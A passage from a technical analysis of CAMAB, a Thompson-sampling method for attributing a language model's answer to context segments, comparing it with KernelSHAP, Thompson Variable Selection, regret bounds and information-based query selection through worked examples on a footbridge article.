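Suppose the next query keeps all three segments and returns 1.5, the same value as the query that kept only segments 1 and 2. The weight of segment 3 now has a mean of almost exactly 0, and its standard deviation has fallen from 1 to 0.14. The user has learned that segment 3 has little effect, but the chance of keeping it next time is still 50%. An irrelevant segment has a true weight of zero, which is the threshold in step 3, so more evidence never leads CAMAB to remove it consistently.

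On the footbridge article, CAMAB would keep the useful sentences in almost every query and continue to keep about half of the 17 irrelevant ones at random, much as uniform sampling does. The timing test is consistent with this. KernelSHAP's subsets average half the context because its sampling weights are symmetric, and CAMAB's queries kept about as many segments (17.2 on average, compared with 16.8 for KernelSHAP), though they had fewer tokens.

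If CAMAB kept only segments with a drawn weight above 0.1, rather than above zero, the chance of keeping segment 3 would fall to 24% and keep falling as the estimate became more precise. However, the rule would also drop segments with small but real effects.

CAMAB is also slow to separate the effects of strong segments that appear together. After the first query in the example, which kept segments 1 and 2 and returned 1.5, the posterior fixed the sum of their weights but not the split. In 29% of draws, one of the two weights is negative, and CAMAB then drops that segment and keeps the other, which settles the split. For sentences 4 and 9 of the footbridge article, which together raise V by 2.0, the figure would be 16%, assuming that the baseline is known. For a pair that raises V by 4, it would be 0.5%. CAMAB therefore takes longer to identify the responsible segment when the joint effect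 is larger, although a user would usually care most about those segments.

This is because Thompson sampling aims to find and take the best action. Russo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that has k ordinary actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the rest 0. An extra action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the index of the winning action. Playing the extra action once would reveal the winner, but its reward is never more than 1/2, so Thompson sampling never chooses it and tries the ordinary actions one by one.

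Removing only sentence 9 from the footbridge article is a similar query. It would lower V but directly measure how much the answer depends on that sentence. CAMAB almost never makes this query once it has good evidence that sentence 9 helps. A user who only wanted a high V wouldn't need an algorithm, because the full article already gives −0.2, the highest value in the example.

### Confusing a segment with the baseline

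If every query so far has kept a segment, the results cannot separate its weight from the baseline because they contain only the sum of the two. The prior then determines how that sum is split. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* gives the general rule for ridge regression: k identical predictors each get 1/k of the coefficient that one of them would get alone. That paper first centres its outcomes on their mean, so the intercept does not share the coefficient with the predictors. In CAMAB, the baseline has the same prior as a segment, so it gets an equal share.

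Suppose a context has one segment, with a true baseline of −3 and a true weight of 2. If the first query keeps the segment, it returns −1. The posterior means of the baseline and the weight are then both about −0.5, so the helpful segment looks harmful. The posterior standard deviation of the weight is 0.71, so Thompson sampling has only a 24% chance of keeping the segment in the next query.

Removing the segment, however, corrects the mistake, because the next query then has an empty context and returns −3, which measures the baseline directly. The posterior means become −2.95 for the baseline and 1.93 for the segment, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for the segment. If CAMAB keeps the segment again, the query returns another −1 and the chance of removing it stays at about 76%, so the correction takes 1.3 rounds on average.

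The opposite error, in which a harmful segment looks helpful, takes longer to correct. It can arise with a measure such as log-odds, but not with log-probabilities, which are never positive. If the baseline is 3 and the segment's weight is −2, the first result is 1, and the baseline and the segment each get a mean of 0.5. CAMAB then keeps the segment 76% of the time, so the first query without it comes after about four rounds on average.

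Even in the first case, the correction is only partial. Once the segment has a score of 1.93, CAMAB keeps it in every query, so the results again contain only the sum. More queries reduce the standard deviation of the segment's weight from 0.14 to 0.10, but no further, because the baseline estimate still depends on a single run without the segment. The precision of a strong segment's score therefore depends on how many early queries happened to leave it out.

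### The first rounds on the footbridge article

With 20 sentences, the baseline causes a less severe problem that lasts longer. Before the first query, every weight has a mean of 0, so the model predicts a V of 0 for every subset, but the true values lie between −2.2 and −0.2. The first result is therefore lower than predicted whichever sentences the query keeps, and the update divides the shortfall equally between the baseline and the kept sentences.

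The first subset is uniformly random, since each sentence has a 50% chance of a positive draw. Suppose it contains ten sentences. The table gives each kept sentence's posterior mean after this query and the chance that CAMAB keeps it in the next query. The last two columns give the same figures for a user who had already run the model on the empty context.

| Useful sentences among the ten | V(S) | Mean weight | Chance of keeping | Mean weight, baseline run first | Chance of keeping, baseline run first |
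|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2.2 | −0.20 | 42% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 9 only | −1.6 | −0.15 | 44% | 0.06 | 52% |
| 4, 13 or both, without 9 | −0.8 | −0.07 | 47% | 0.14 | 56% |
| 9, together with 4, 13 or both | −0.2 | −0.02 | 49% | 0.20 | 58% |

The ten sentences that the first query left out all stay at a mean of 0 and a chance of 50%. With the baseline run, a good result raises the kept sentences above them. Without it, the omitted sentences look better than the kept ones even when the kept ones preserve the answer perfectly.

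The published algorithm includes neither of two small fixes. One is an extra run, which uses 5% of a budget of 20. The other is to raise the baseline's prior variance from 1 to 100, which needs no extra queries. The baseline would then account for about 91% of the shortfall from a query with ten sentences, and the sentences' weights would stay close to zero.

Thompson sampling gradually corrects the baseline. Sentences with negative means drop out more often, so the subsets shrink, and results from smaller subsets are more informative about the baseline. After a first query with ten sentences, the update assigns one eleventh of the shortfall to the baseline. With two sentences, it would assign one third. The subsets shrink only slightly at first. After a first result of −2.2, the second subset has an expected size of 9.2 sentences.

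For the same reason, CAMAB's early queries are close to random. The model has 21 weights, and each query measures only one combination of them. After ten queries, at least 11 independent combinations still have their full prior variance of 1, so the average variance of the 21 weights is at least 11/21, or 0.52. At that variance, a sentence with a posterior mean of 0.7 has an 83% chance of staying in the next query, and one with a mean of 0.2 has a 61% chance. A user with a budget of 20 queries uses at least half of them before the results have much influence on the subsets. Pan and colleagues report their largest lead over KernelSHAP on question answering at this budget, which is a little surprising and suggests that the prior may account for some of the lead.

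Estimates can also become confident and wrong. Pan and colleagues warn that CAMAB may converge to "suboptimal local solutions" if it does not explore enough. The duplicate sentences in the footbridge article can produce something close to this. Suppose the user has subtracted the baseline and looks only at sentence 1, which is about tolls, and sentences 4 and 13. Keeping sentence 4 alone returns 1.4, as does keeping sentence 13 alone or keeping all three. The linear model predicts 2.8 for sentences 4 and 13 together, so it fits the last result by giving sentence 1 a weight of −1.33, with a standard deviation of only 0.17. CAMAB then has practically no chance of ever drawing a positive weight for sentence 1 from this posterior.

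The next query therefore keeps only sentences 4 and 13. It returns 1.4, which contradicts the prediction, and the mean of sentence 1 rises to −0.45. The chance of keeping sentence 1 is still only about one in 5,000, so CAMAB almost certainly runs the same query again. After five such runs, the mean is −0.12 and the chance is one in eight. CAMAB recovers only because the update counts each repeat as new evidence. In a longer article, the other sentences would vary between queries, so these would not be exact repeats, but the toll sentence's score could still be inaccurate for much of a small query budget.

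### Crediting the whole reward to every segment

All of these difficulties arise because a query returns one number for the whole subset. Much of the work on choosing sets of arms by Thompson sampling instead assumes semi-bandit feedback, which gives a separate number for each chosen arm. Wang and Chen (2018), in *Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, keep a Beta distribution for each arm. In each round they draw one number from each distribution, play the set that would be best for those numbers, and update each played arm from its own result. They count a fractional result such as 0.7 as a win with a probability of 70%. This update is correct only if the arms' results are independent of each other.

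Pan and colleagues call their approach "Combinatorial Linear Thompson Sampling", a name that *Efficient Learning in Large-Scale Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2014) had already used for a different algorithm. The earlier algorithm also has a joint normal posterior, but it observes a separate weight for each element it chooses.

The first version of CAMAB, from June 2025, followed Wang and Chen's method without the feedback it requires. Pan and colleagues gave each segment a normal distribution with mean 1/N and variance 1, where N is the number of segments. Each round kept the 20% of segments with the highest draws. The reward was a sum of token probabilities, rescaled to equal 0 for the empty context and 1 for the full one, and the noise variance was set to 1. The paper describes the reward as the total contribution of the kept segments, but its update treats the whole reward as a measurement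 of each kept segment.

On the footbridge article, this version keeps four sentences per round. Suppose the first round keeps sentences 1, 2, 4 and 9, and the reward is 1 because 4 and 9 preserve the answer. All four sentences then have a mean of (0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.525, although sentences 1 and 2 are about tolls. If a later round keeps sentences 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the reward is 0, the means of sentences 1 and 2 both fall to (0.05 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.35.

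In this version, a segment's score is essentially the average reward of the subsets that contained it. An irrelevant sentence can keep a high score as long as it appears alongside useful ones, which makes CAMAB more likely to choose it again. The joint linear model in the 2026 version is a clear improvement, because the result for a subset that contains sentences 4 and 9 but not sentence 1 also changes the estimate for sentence 1.

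### Thompson Variable Selection

Separate distributions work well when each arm returns its own result. *Variable Selection via Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Ročková, 2021) uses them to find which columns of a dataset influence an outcome, such as which mutations make a virus resistant to a drug. Its method, Thompson Variable Selection (TVS), chooses subsets by Thompson sampling, but it explains a whole dataset rather than a single answer.

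Each variable i has an unknown probability θᵢ of earning a reward when TVS chooses it, with a Beta(1, 1) prior. In every round, TVS draws a value of θᵢ for each variable and keeps the variables whose draw is at least 0.5. It then fits a model to the kept variables and gives each one a reward of 1 if the model uses it and 0 if not. These rewards update the Beta distributions just as wins and losses on a slot machine would. At the end, TVS selects the variables whose posterior mean is at least 0.5.

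The threshold of 0.5 comes from the total reward that Liu and Ročková assign to a subset,

R(S) = Σ over i in S of log(C + γᵢ),

where γᵢ is the reward of variable i and C is a constant between 0 and 1. They set C to (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, so that a rewarded variable adds 0.48 to the total and an unrewarded one subtracts 0.48. A variable with a drawn probability θᵢ then has an expected contribution of 0.48(2θᵢ − 1), which is positive when θᵢ is above 0.5. Like CAMAB, TVS keeps every variable whose drawn contribution is positive. A smaller C makes failures more costly and raises the threshold.

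TVS and CAMAB differ in how often they select irrelevant inputs. In TVS, an irrelevant variable usually receives no reward, so its posterior moves away from the threshold. Its chance of selection halves with each failure, from 1/2 at the start to 1/16 after three. In CAMAB, an irrelevant segment has a true weight exactly at the threshold, so its chance of selection stays near 1/2 however often a query includes it.

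TVS fits Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a model that predicts an outcome by adding up the predictions of many small decision trees. Fitting starts with one collection of trees and changes it at random, step by step, favouring collections that fit the data well. In the version for a fixed dataset, TVS rewards a variable if any tree branches on it after M steps. In the version for data that arrives in batches, TVS fits BART to each new batch and rewards the variables that the trees branch on at least once per collection, on average.

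### What Thompson Variable Selection found

Liu and Ročková first tested TVS on simulated data with 300 observations and 10,000 variables, of which five mattered. The effects included a quadratic curve and the sine of a product of two variables. With ten trees and 100 steps per round, the inclusion probabilities of all five variables rose above 0.5 within about 300 rounds, which took less than 40 seconds. With 1,000 steps per round, TVS needed about 200 rounds and just under two minutes. BART on all 10,000 variables at once, with 50 trees and 50,000 steps, took about eight and a half minutes and missed the variable with the quadratic effect.

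A broader comparison covered four kinds of simulated data, with 50 datasets of each. After 500 rounds, TVS made the fewest errors overall, counting both missed and wrongly selected variables. DART, a version of BART designed for sparse data, also selected well but took much longer. TVS could stop earlier, once its selection had stayed the same for 100 rounds. With 10,000 variables, this happened after about 300 rounds, and the selection contained fewer false discoveries but missed more true variables.

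On a dataset with 20,000 observations and 1,000 correlated variables, BART took 70 minutes and made 29 errors. The batch version of TVS made no errors in about three minutes, using one pass through the data with batches of 1,000 and 10,000 BART steps per batch. But BART on a random sample of only 1,000 observations made just one error in 75 seconds, so most of the improvement over the 70-minute run is available without any bandit method. TVS also depends heavily on batch size. With batches of 100, it missed at least three of the five true variables even after ten passes through the data.

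On real data, Liu and Ročková looked for HIV mutations that cause resistance to the drug lopinavir, with 206 candidate mutations and 824 samples. All but one of the mutations that TVS selected were at positions that an independent study had linked to treatment. The lasso found more of the linked positions, but it also selected many others. In sales data from about 177,000 households, they added 227 artificial variables that imitated the real ones but were unrelated to sales. TVS selected none of them when the batches were large enough, while the lasso selected 14. DART selected four, but it ran on only 10,000 households because the full dataset did not fit in memory.

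These experiments support Thompson sampling for choosing subsets when each variable has its own reward and the method can run for hundreds of rounds. They are weaker evidence for attribution with a language model on a budget of 20 to 100 queries, because TVS had not settled that early in any of the offline tests.

### Why an ablated language model returns no separate rewards

TVS can reward each variable separately because it trains a new tree model in every round and checks which of the chosen variables the trees branch on. A round with 50 variables therefore yields 50 results. An ablation query uses an already trained language model and returns a single V(S) for all the kept sentences together.

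The user could try to divide V among the kept sentences. Liu and Ročková considered dividing a joint reward for TVS, with the Shapley value as an example, but chose to collect individual rewards instead. Using Shapley values to divide V would be circular for attribution, since they are often what the user wants to estimate.

Asking the language model to cite its sources would produce a separate result for each sentence, but Pan and colleagues point out that the citations are not guaranteed to match the text the model relied on. A more reliable way is to remove each kept sentence in turn and measure how far V falls. For a subset of ten sentences, this takes ten runs on top of the first, so a budget of 100 queries would allow only nine rounds.

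## What regret bounds guarantee and what attribution needs

Pan and colleagues, citing Agrawal and Goyal, describe linear Thompson sampling as "renowned for balancing exploration and exploitation". The theorem behind that reputation bounds cumulative regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. The bound supports CAMAB only if it is low enough to matter at around 40 queries and low regret is useful for attribution, and neither condition holds very well.

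### The bound for linear rewards

Suppose there are d weights, N possible actions and T rounds, and the average reward of an action is a weighted sum of its features. Agrawal and Goyal proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of their algorithm is at most a constant times the smaller of

d^(3/2) · √T · L and d · √(T · log N) · L,

where L = ln T + √(ln T · ln(1/δ)).

The proof bounds the regret in each round by the uncertainty about the action played, then sums these uncertainties. The d^(3/2) in the bound is the product of three factors of √d.

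The first factor comes from estimation. With d weights to estimate, the predicted value of a subset can be wrong by about √d posterior standard deviations, and an algorithm that underrates the best subset by that much might never try it. Agrawal and Goyal therefore widen the draws by a similar factor. In each round, the value drawn for the best subset then has at least a 5% chance of exceeding its true value, as long as the estimates are within their expected error.

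The wider draws also add errors. The algorithm plays the subset with the highest draw among many, and the largest of these errors can exceed the widened standard deviation by another factor of √d, or √(log N) if that is smaller.

The last factor comes from the sum of the standard deviations of the subsets played, which is at most 5√(dT ln T). The √T appears because the standard deviation of a repeatedly measured quantity falls as 1/√t, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is about 2√T. The √d appears because the algorithm has d independent combinations of weights to measure.

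A context of 40 sentences has d = 41, counting the baseline. With T = 40, the first expression is about 1,660 before multiplying by L, which is about 7 for δ = 0.05. The second, with N = 2^40 subsets, is about 1,365. The theorem assumes that the regret in each round is at most 1, so even a policy that picked the worst subset every time would have a total regret of at most 40. If V ranged over 2.0, as in the footbridge article, the maximum would be 80, still far below the bound. Ignoring L and the constant, the bound drops below one unit per round only after about 47,000 queries.

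A sharper proof would not help much, because Agrawal and Goyal cite a lower bound of order d√T for problems with unlimited actions, and d√T is already 259 here. Their theorem also requires the average reward to be exactly linear, and duplicate sentences violate this assumption. Agrawal and Goyal knew of no algorithm with a useful regret bound when the linear model is wrong.

### CAMAB's narrower draws

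CAMAB doesn't widen its draws, so the theorem would not cover it even with 47,000 queries. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, showed that the widening can't simply be dropped from the proof. For Thompson sampling without widening, they cite a bound of order d√T on regret averaged over problems drawn from the prior. The bound requires the prior and noise to match the algorithm's assumptions. When they don't match, Hamidi and Bayati construct problems in which the algorithm loses a fixed amount per round for a number of rounds exponential in d.

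An algorithm can produce biased estimates just by assuming more noise than there is. In one construction, the algorithm assumes a noise variance of 1, but the measurements are exact. It measures each of two weights once and, because it assumes noise, sets each estimate to half the measured value. It then measures one of them again, usually the one with the higher estimate, and moves that estimate to two thirds of the true value. Higher weights get this correction more often than lower ones, so the sum of the two estimates is too high by 0.054 on average.

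Hamidi and Bayati repeat this for many pairs of weights. They then give the algorithm a choice between an empty action, which always pays zero, and an action that pays more when the weights are low. The accumulated bias makes the second action look bad even when it is good. Choosing the empty action provides no information, so the algorithm cannot correct the error.

CAMAB also assumes more random noise than a nearly repeatable V contains, but the failure in this construction appears only in very large problems. The accumulated bias is only about a quarter of the posterior standard deviation of the second action's value with 20 pairs of weights, but about six standard deviations with 10,000 pairs. CAMAB can also keep or remove each segment separately, which the construction does not allow. The result therefore removes a guarantee but does not show that CAMAB fails on 40 sentences.

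In *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026) treat the widening as a change to the posterior itself, counting each result as a fraction α of an observation, with α proportional to 1/d. They obtain a bound of order d^(3/2)·√T·log T, which they call the best known. If α were 1/41, this would amount to raising CAMAB's noise variance from 0.01 to 0.41. For comparison, the misfit of the best linear surrogate for the footbridge article corresponds to a variance of 0.12.

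### Logarithmic bounds for separate rewards

Regret can grow much more slowly, in proportion to log T, when the best action beats every other by a fixed gap. Wang and Chen proved such a bound for semi-bandit feedback. They assume that the arms' results are independent, that a set's average reward depends smoothly on its arms' averages, and that the algorithm can always find the exact best set for its draws.

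The bound also has a term that doesn't grow with T but is exponential in k*, the number of arms in the best set:

(8Δmax/ε²) · (4/ε² + 1)^k* · log(k*/ε²).

Here Δmax is the largest possible loss in a round. When the reward is a plain sum, ε must be smaller than the smallest gap divided by 2(k*² + 2). With three useful arms and a smallest gap of 0.6, ε must be below 0.027, and the term exceeds 10^15.

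Part of this comes from the proof technique, but Wang and Chen show that some exponential dependence is real. In their example, the player chooses between a single arm that always yields 0.5 and a set of k* arms whose reward is the product of their results. Each arm in the set always returns 1, so the set is better. But Thompson sampling starts by drawing a value for each of these arms uniformly between 0 and 1, and it tries the set only when the product of the draws is at least 0.5. The expected number of rounds before it first tries the set grows at least as fast as 2^k*.

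The exponential term disappears if the reward is the sum of the chosen arms' results and the player may choose any set of up to k arms. The algorithm can then compare arms one at a time, and the proof no longer assumes that their results are independent.

Liu and Ročková proved a bound for Thompson Variable Selection that allows a variable's chance of reward to depend on which others are present. With p variables, of which q* matter, the regret is at most

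Δmax · [8p · log T / α² + c(α) · q* + (2 + 4/α²) · p],

where c(α) depends only on α. The assumption behind α is strong. Every variable that matters must have a chance of reward above 0.5 + α in every subset that contains it, and every other variable must stay below 0.5 − α. Duplicates can easily break this, because a model that already has one copy has little reason to use the second.

No policy's regret can exceed T · Δmax, so the bound is informative only when the bracket is smaller than T. With 20 variables, this takes at least 5,900 rounds, even if α is close to its maximum of 0.5. Liu and Ročková also proved that the chosen subset equals the correct one in all but finitely many rounds. Low regret leads to correct selection in their setting because including an irrelevant variable lowers the reward, whereas keeping a sentence about tolls does not.

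### Exponential regret with two allowed sets

Wang and Chen's example multiplies the arms' results, but Thompson sampling can also perform poorly when the results are added, as Zhang and Combes (2021) showed in *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions*. Their player chooses between two sets of m arms with no arm in common. Every arm in the first set always gives a reward of 1. Each arm in the second gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − Δ/m, so the second set's total reward per round is Δ lower on average.

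Suppose each set has ten arms, Δ is 0.5, and the algorithm starts with the second set. After many rounds, it has estimated that this set earns about 9.5. It has never tried the first set, so each arm there still has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. To choose the first set, the algorithm must draw ten numbers from these distributions that sum to at least about 9.5. One draw near 1 is plausible, but ten in the same round are very unlikely, and the probability of reaching that sum is 0.5^10/10!, or about one in 3.7 billion.

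Not every run gets stuck, because the algorithm can escape in the early rounds, before it has learned much about the second set. In more than one in ten simulated runs with 14 arms per set, Thompson sampling took at least 50,000 rounds to try the better set for the first time. Zhang and Combes also tried forcing the algorithm to explore for a fixed number of rounds at the start, but they prove that for any such number, regret becomes exponential again if the gap is small enough. Algorithms that rank sets by an upper confidence limit, with no random draws, had regret several orders of magnitude lower on the larger problems.

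### The mismatched sampling paradox

*Thompson Sampling For Combinatorial Bandits* (Zhang and Combes, 2024) presents a version of Thompson sampling that avoids exponential regret on such problems. It draws each arm's value from a normal distribution centred on the arm's average result, even when every result is 0 or 1, and makes the distribution much wider than usual. With 50 arms per set, the standard deviation is about 10 times the usual one at round 100 and about 8 times at round 20,000. The factor eventually falls to 2.

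The regret of this version still grows with log T, and the remaining terms are polynomial in the size of the problem. That guarantee is weak at this scale because one term grows as roughly the 30th power of m. The simulations are more persuasive. Zhang and Combes gave the player two sets of 50 arms, one paying 70% of the time and the other 90%, and ran each algorithm 100 times for 20,000 rounds. With Beta distributions, which correctly represent results of 0 or 1, average regret grew almost linearly. With normal distributions, it was far lower. In a second experiment with 5 to 65 arms per set, regret rose quickly with the number of arms for the Beta versions but hardly changed for the normal version.

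This is called the mismatched sampling paradox. A player who knows how the rewards arise and samples from the correct posterior can do exponentially worse than one who samples from a well-chosen wrong distribution. The simulation makes the reason fairly clear. Once the algorithm has learned that the worse set earns about 35, it picks the untested set only if the values it draws for that set total at least 35. With uniform draws, the total has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 2, so the chance of reaching 35 is less than one in a million. Draws from the wide normal distributions are not capped at 1 and reach that total far more often.

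Neither result applies directly to CAMAB, which receives one number per query and may choose any subset. CAMAB can include a wrongly rejected sentence again as soon as that sentence's own draw is positive, even if the draws for 49 others are not high in the same round. A user who had to choose which of two long documents to keep whole, but modelled every sentence separately, would be closer to the dangerous case. The paradox still suggests treating CAMAB's noise variance as a setting that controls exploration, because even a correct estimate of the noise may not be the best value for sampling.

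### No regret and no information

A more basic problem is that even a strong regret bound wouldn't ensure that a policy learns what each segment contributes. If every segment either helps or makes no difference, the full context has the highest possible V, so a policy that queries it every time has zero regret but learns nothing about individual segments. This follows from the definition of regret and doesn't depend on any experiment.

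On the footbridge article, 40 such queries would all return −0.2. CAMAB's update would divide this equally between the baseline and the 20 sentences, so every sentence would score −0.01. The variance of each weight would fall only from 1 to 0.95. Forty random subsets would have an expected regret of 26, because an average subset has a V of −0.85, but they would separate the useful sentences from the rest far better.

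Low regret is compatible with learning something. The 20 leave-one-out queries on the footbridge article have a total regret of only 0.6, since only the removal of sentence 9 lowers V. The trouble is specific to segments that matter. If the linear model is correct and no weight is negative, the cumulative regret is

Regret(T) = Σ over i of wᵢ · nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of queries that leave out segment i. Irrelevant segments cost nothing to remove, while each removal of a segment costs exactly the weight that the user is trying to measure. An algorithm whose regret grows with log T can therefore leave out a strong segment only about log T times, and without those queries it can't separate the segment's weight from the baseline.

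CAMAB doesn't query the full context every time, but it rarely removes a segment it has found to be strong. A penalty for each segment kept would change which action is best. A low-regret algorithm would then favour a small sufficient subset, which may leave out duplicates.

### Why low cumulative regret worsens the final choice

The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues describes the same conflict for ordinary slot machines. Suppose that a strategy's expected cumulative regret after n rounds is at most a constant times some function ε(n), whatever the machines' payout rates. Then for any three or more machines with different payout rates below 100%, there is an order of the machines for which the expected simple regret is at least

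(Δ/2) · e^(−D · ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best two machines and D depends on the payout rates. The best strategies for cumulative regret have ε(n) = ln n, so this limit falls only as a power of n. If the player pulls every machine equally often and recommends the one with the best average, simple regret falls exponentially.

The proof uses the case where the best machine pays nothing on its first several pulls and so looks no better than the worst. A strategy with logarithmic regret can't keep testing machines that look this bad. If the best machine pays half the time, a player who gives up on it after ln(1,000), or about seven, straight failures has a 1 in 128 chance of being misled. For a player who spreads 1,000 pulls equally over three machines, the chance is about 10^−100.

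The theorem assumes that payouts are random and that one machine's payouts give no information about another's, so its numbers don't apply to ablation. Simple regret also needs a different definition, because if the arms are subsets, the user already knows a nearly perfect arm, the full context. For attribution, the final recommendation has to be a segment or a set of k segments, and the loss is the total score of the true top k minus the total score of the recommendation.

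### Methods built to identify the best arm

Liu and Ročková note that Thompson sampling aims to minimise regret and does not necessarily select the best arms. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) adapts it to finding the best arm with top-two sampling. The algorithm draws from the posterior and finds the arm that is best under that draw. With some probability, often one half, it measures that arm. Otherwise it keeps drawing until a different arm is best, and measures that one. Ordinary Thompson sampling measures an arm 95% of the time once the posterior probability that it is best reaches 95%, whereas top-two sampling still uses about half of its measurements on the most plausible rivals. A refined version adjusts this share as results come in, to make the evidence against the closest rival as strong as possible.

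For attribution, the arms would be segments, and the algorithm would compare the leading segment with its rival by keeping one and removing the other. In the three-segment example, segment 1 has a weight of about 1.39 after two queries and segment 3 is still untested, so segment 3 would almost always be the rival. A query that kept segment 3 and removed segment 1 would settle the comparison, but CAMAB would almost never run it.

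The result of such a comparison depends on which other segments are present. Suppose the user compares sentences 4 and 9 of the footbridge article. If sentence 13 is absent, V is 0.8 higher with sentence 4 than with sentence 9. If sentence 13 is present, V is 0.6 higher with sentence 9, because sentence 13 already supplies the year. The average difference is 0.1 in favour of sentence 4, which matches the difference between their Shapley values. The remaining sentences should therefore vary at random from query to query.

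Another approach fixes the budget in advance and eliminates arms in stages. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects, which measures all the remaining arms equally often in each phase and then discards the one with the lowest average. For K arms and n measurements, its simple regret is of order

exp(−c · n / (H · ln K)), with H = Σ 1/Δᵢ²,

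where Δᵢ is how far arm i falls short of the best and c is a constant. H measures the difficulty of the problem. With the footbridge weights of 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and seventeen zeros, sentence 9 contributes 100 to H and the seventeen irrelevant sentences together contribute about 35. A user who measured every sentence finely enough for the closest contest would face a difficulty of 20 × 100 = 2,000, so elimination looks like a very large saving.

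Most of that saving depends on measuring one arm at a time. A random ablation tests all 20 sentences at once, so a query that tests sentence 9 also gives information about the others. If the linear model holds with noise variance σ², then n random subsets estimate the difference between two weights with variance of about 8σ²/n, once n is well above the number of weights. Queries that always keep exactly one of the two reduce this to 4σ²/n, the lowest possible value. Concentrating on the closest pair therefore saves at most half the queries. With 100 queries and the footbridge misfit, it would raise the chance of ranking sentence 4 above sentence 9 from about 84% to about 92%.

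Fixed-budget methods for linear bandits combine elimination with this information sharing. In each phase, they choose queries that estimate the differences between the remaining candidates as precisely as possible, refit the weights, and discard the weaker half. For 20 sentences and 60 queries, four phases of 15 could reduce the candidates to 10, 5, 2 and 1. But the first phase would have only 15 queries for 20 weights, so the prior would partly determine which 10 sentences survive. A useful sentence discarded in that phase would not be reconsidered.

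### Twenty to sixty queries

The best reply to the full-context objection is that CAMAB stops long before the problem could become serious. With 41 weights, its first 20 or so queries are close to random, so they leave out even useful sentences often enough for the algorithm to learn about them.

The loss of precision depends on the query budget, T. Suppose one algorithm removes a strong segment in about ln T of its T queries, while another removes it in half of them. If the effects of the other segments are known, the variance of the segment's estimated weight is σ² times the sum of 1/(queries with the segment) and 1/(queries without it).

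| Queries | Removals, low-regret algorithm | Removals, random subsets | Ratio of variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 4 | 30 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 278 |

CAMAB probably does better than the figures in the low-regret column at small budgets because it starts out nearly random. If it left out a strong sentence in 7 of 40 queries, the variance would be 1.7 times that of random subsets. That increase is modest, but the calculation shows no gain in precision to offset it. If CAMAB beats random subsets at the same budget, the reason must be something else, such as its prior or the kind of context in which it measures each segment.

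Bubeck and colleagues found a similar dependence on the budget for multi-armed bandits. Some strategies designed for low cumulative regret made better final recommendations than uniform exploration when the number of pulls was small or moderate, although uniform exploration does better in the long run. When the arms are separate, a strategy that soon abandons poor arms has more pulls left for those that could be the best.

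Pan and colleagues' question-answering results fit this pattern. They removed the five highest-scoring segments from the full context and measured how far V fell, so a larger fall means better scores. After 60 queries the fall was 0.733 for CAMAB and 0.710 for KernelSHAP. After 100 queries CAMAB had stopped improving, at 0.730, while KernelSHAP had reached 0.747.

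## Choosing queries by the information they give

CAMAB draws one set of weights and queries the subset that would have the highest V if those weights were true. A user who wants accurate scores can instead query the subset whose result should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. In the Bayesian linear model, this choice depends only on the posterior covariance, so it ignores the query results.

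### How much a query tells

Let Σ be the posterior covariance of the weights. Entropy expresses the uncertainty of a distribution as a single number. For d weights with a normal posterior, it is

½ · log₂((2πe)^d · |Σ|) bits,

where the determinant |Σ| grows with the volume of the region in which the weights probably lie. A query x adds x xᵀ/σ² to the precision matrix, and a standard identity for determinants then gives

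|Σ after the query| = |Σ| / (1 + xᵀΣx/σ²).

The information gain is the fall in entropy, which is therefore

½ · log₂(1 + xᵀΣx/σ²) bits.

If the noise variance is the same for every query, candidates differ only in xᵀΣx, the variance of the surrogate's prediction for the subset. The most informative query is therefore the one with the most uncertain prediction.

In the three-segment example, the first query kept segments 1 and 2 and returned 1.5. With a noise variance of 0.01, the candidates for the next query compare as follows.

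| Segments kept next | Variance of the prediction | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 again | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.01 | 3.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.50 | 3.6 |

The rule picks either segments 1 and 3 or segments 2 and 3, which tie for first. It ranks a repeat of the first query last, but CAMAB would choose that repeat 35% of the time.

In the footbridge article, with the baseline known, the variance of a prediction under the prior equals the number of sentences kept, so the rule's first query keeps all 20. The result fixes the sum of the 20 weights. The variance for k sentences is then about k − k²/20, which is highest at k = 10, so the second query keeps any ten sentences. The third keeps five of those ten and five of the others. After the first query, the rule produces subsets of about half the article, much like uniform sampling, but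 spreads the sentences more evenly across them.

### Focused sampling in BayesLIME

Slack and colleagues use the prediction variance in a procedure called focused sampling, which works as follows.

1. Run the model on S random perturbations and fit the Bayesian surrogate.
2. Generate a pool of A random candidates and compute each one's predictive variance, which is (1 + xᵀΣx/σ²) · s² · N/(N − 2) after N queries.
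3. Draw B candidates from the pool with probabilities proportional to exp(variance/τ). A low temperature τ favours the most uncertain candidates, and a high one makes the draw almost uniform.
4. Run the model on the drawn candidates, refit the surrogate and return to step 2.

The results affect step 3 only through s², the estimate of the misfit, which scales every candidate's variance equally. The procedure therefore favours uncertain candidates more strongly when the fit is poor and comes closer to random sampling when the fit is good.

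Slack and colleagues tested focused sampling on 100 photographs of French bulldogs, each divided into 20 regions. They measured errors against scores computed from 10,000 random perturbations. The absolute errors summed to 0.1 after 300 queries with focused sampling, while random sampling needed more than 450. They also report a speed-up of up to two times. On another measure, the posterior density of a zero error, focused sampling stabilised within about 200 queries and random sampling after more than 1,000. That comparison is less convincing because it uses the surrogate's errors on the queried perturbations, and the two methods queried different perturbations.

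### EAGLE's locality weight

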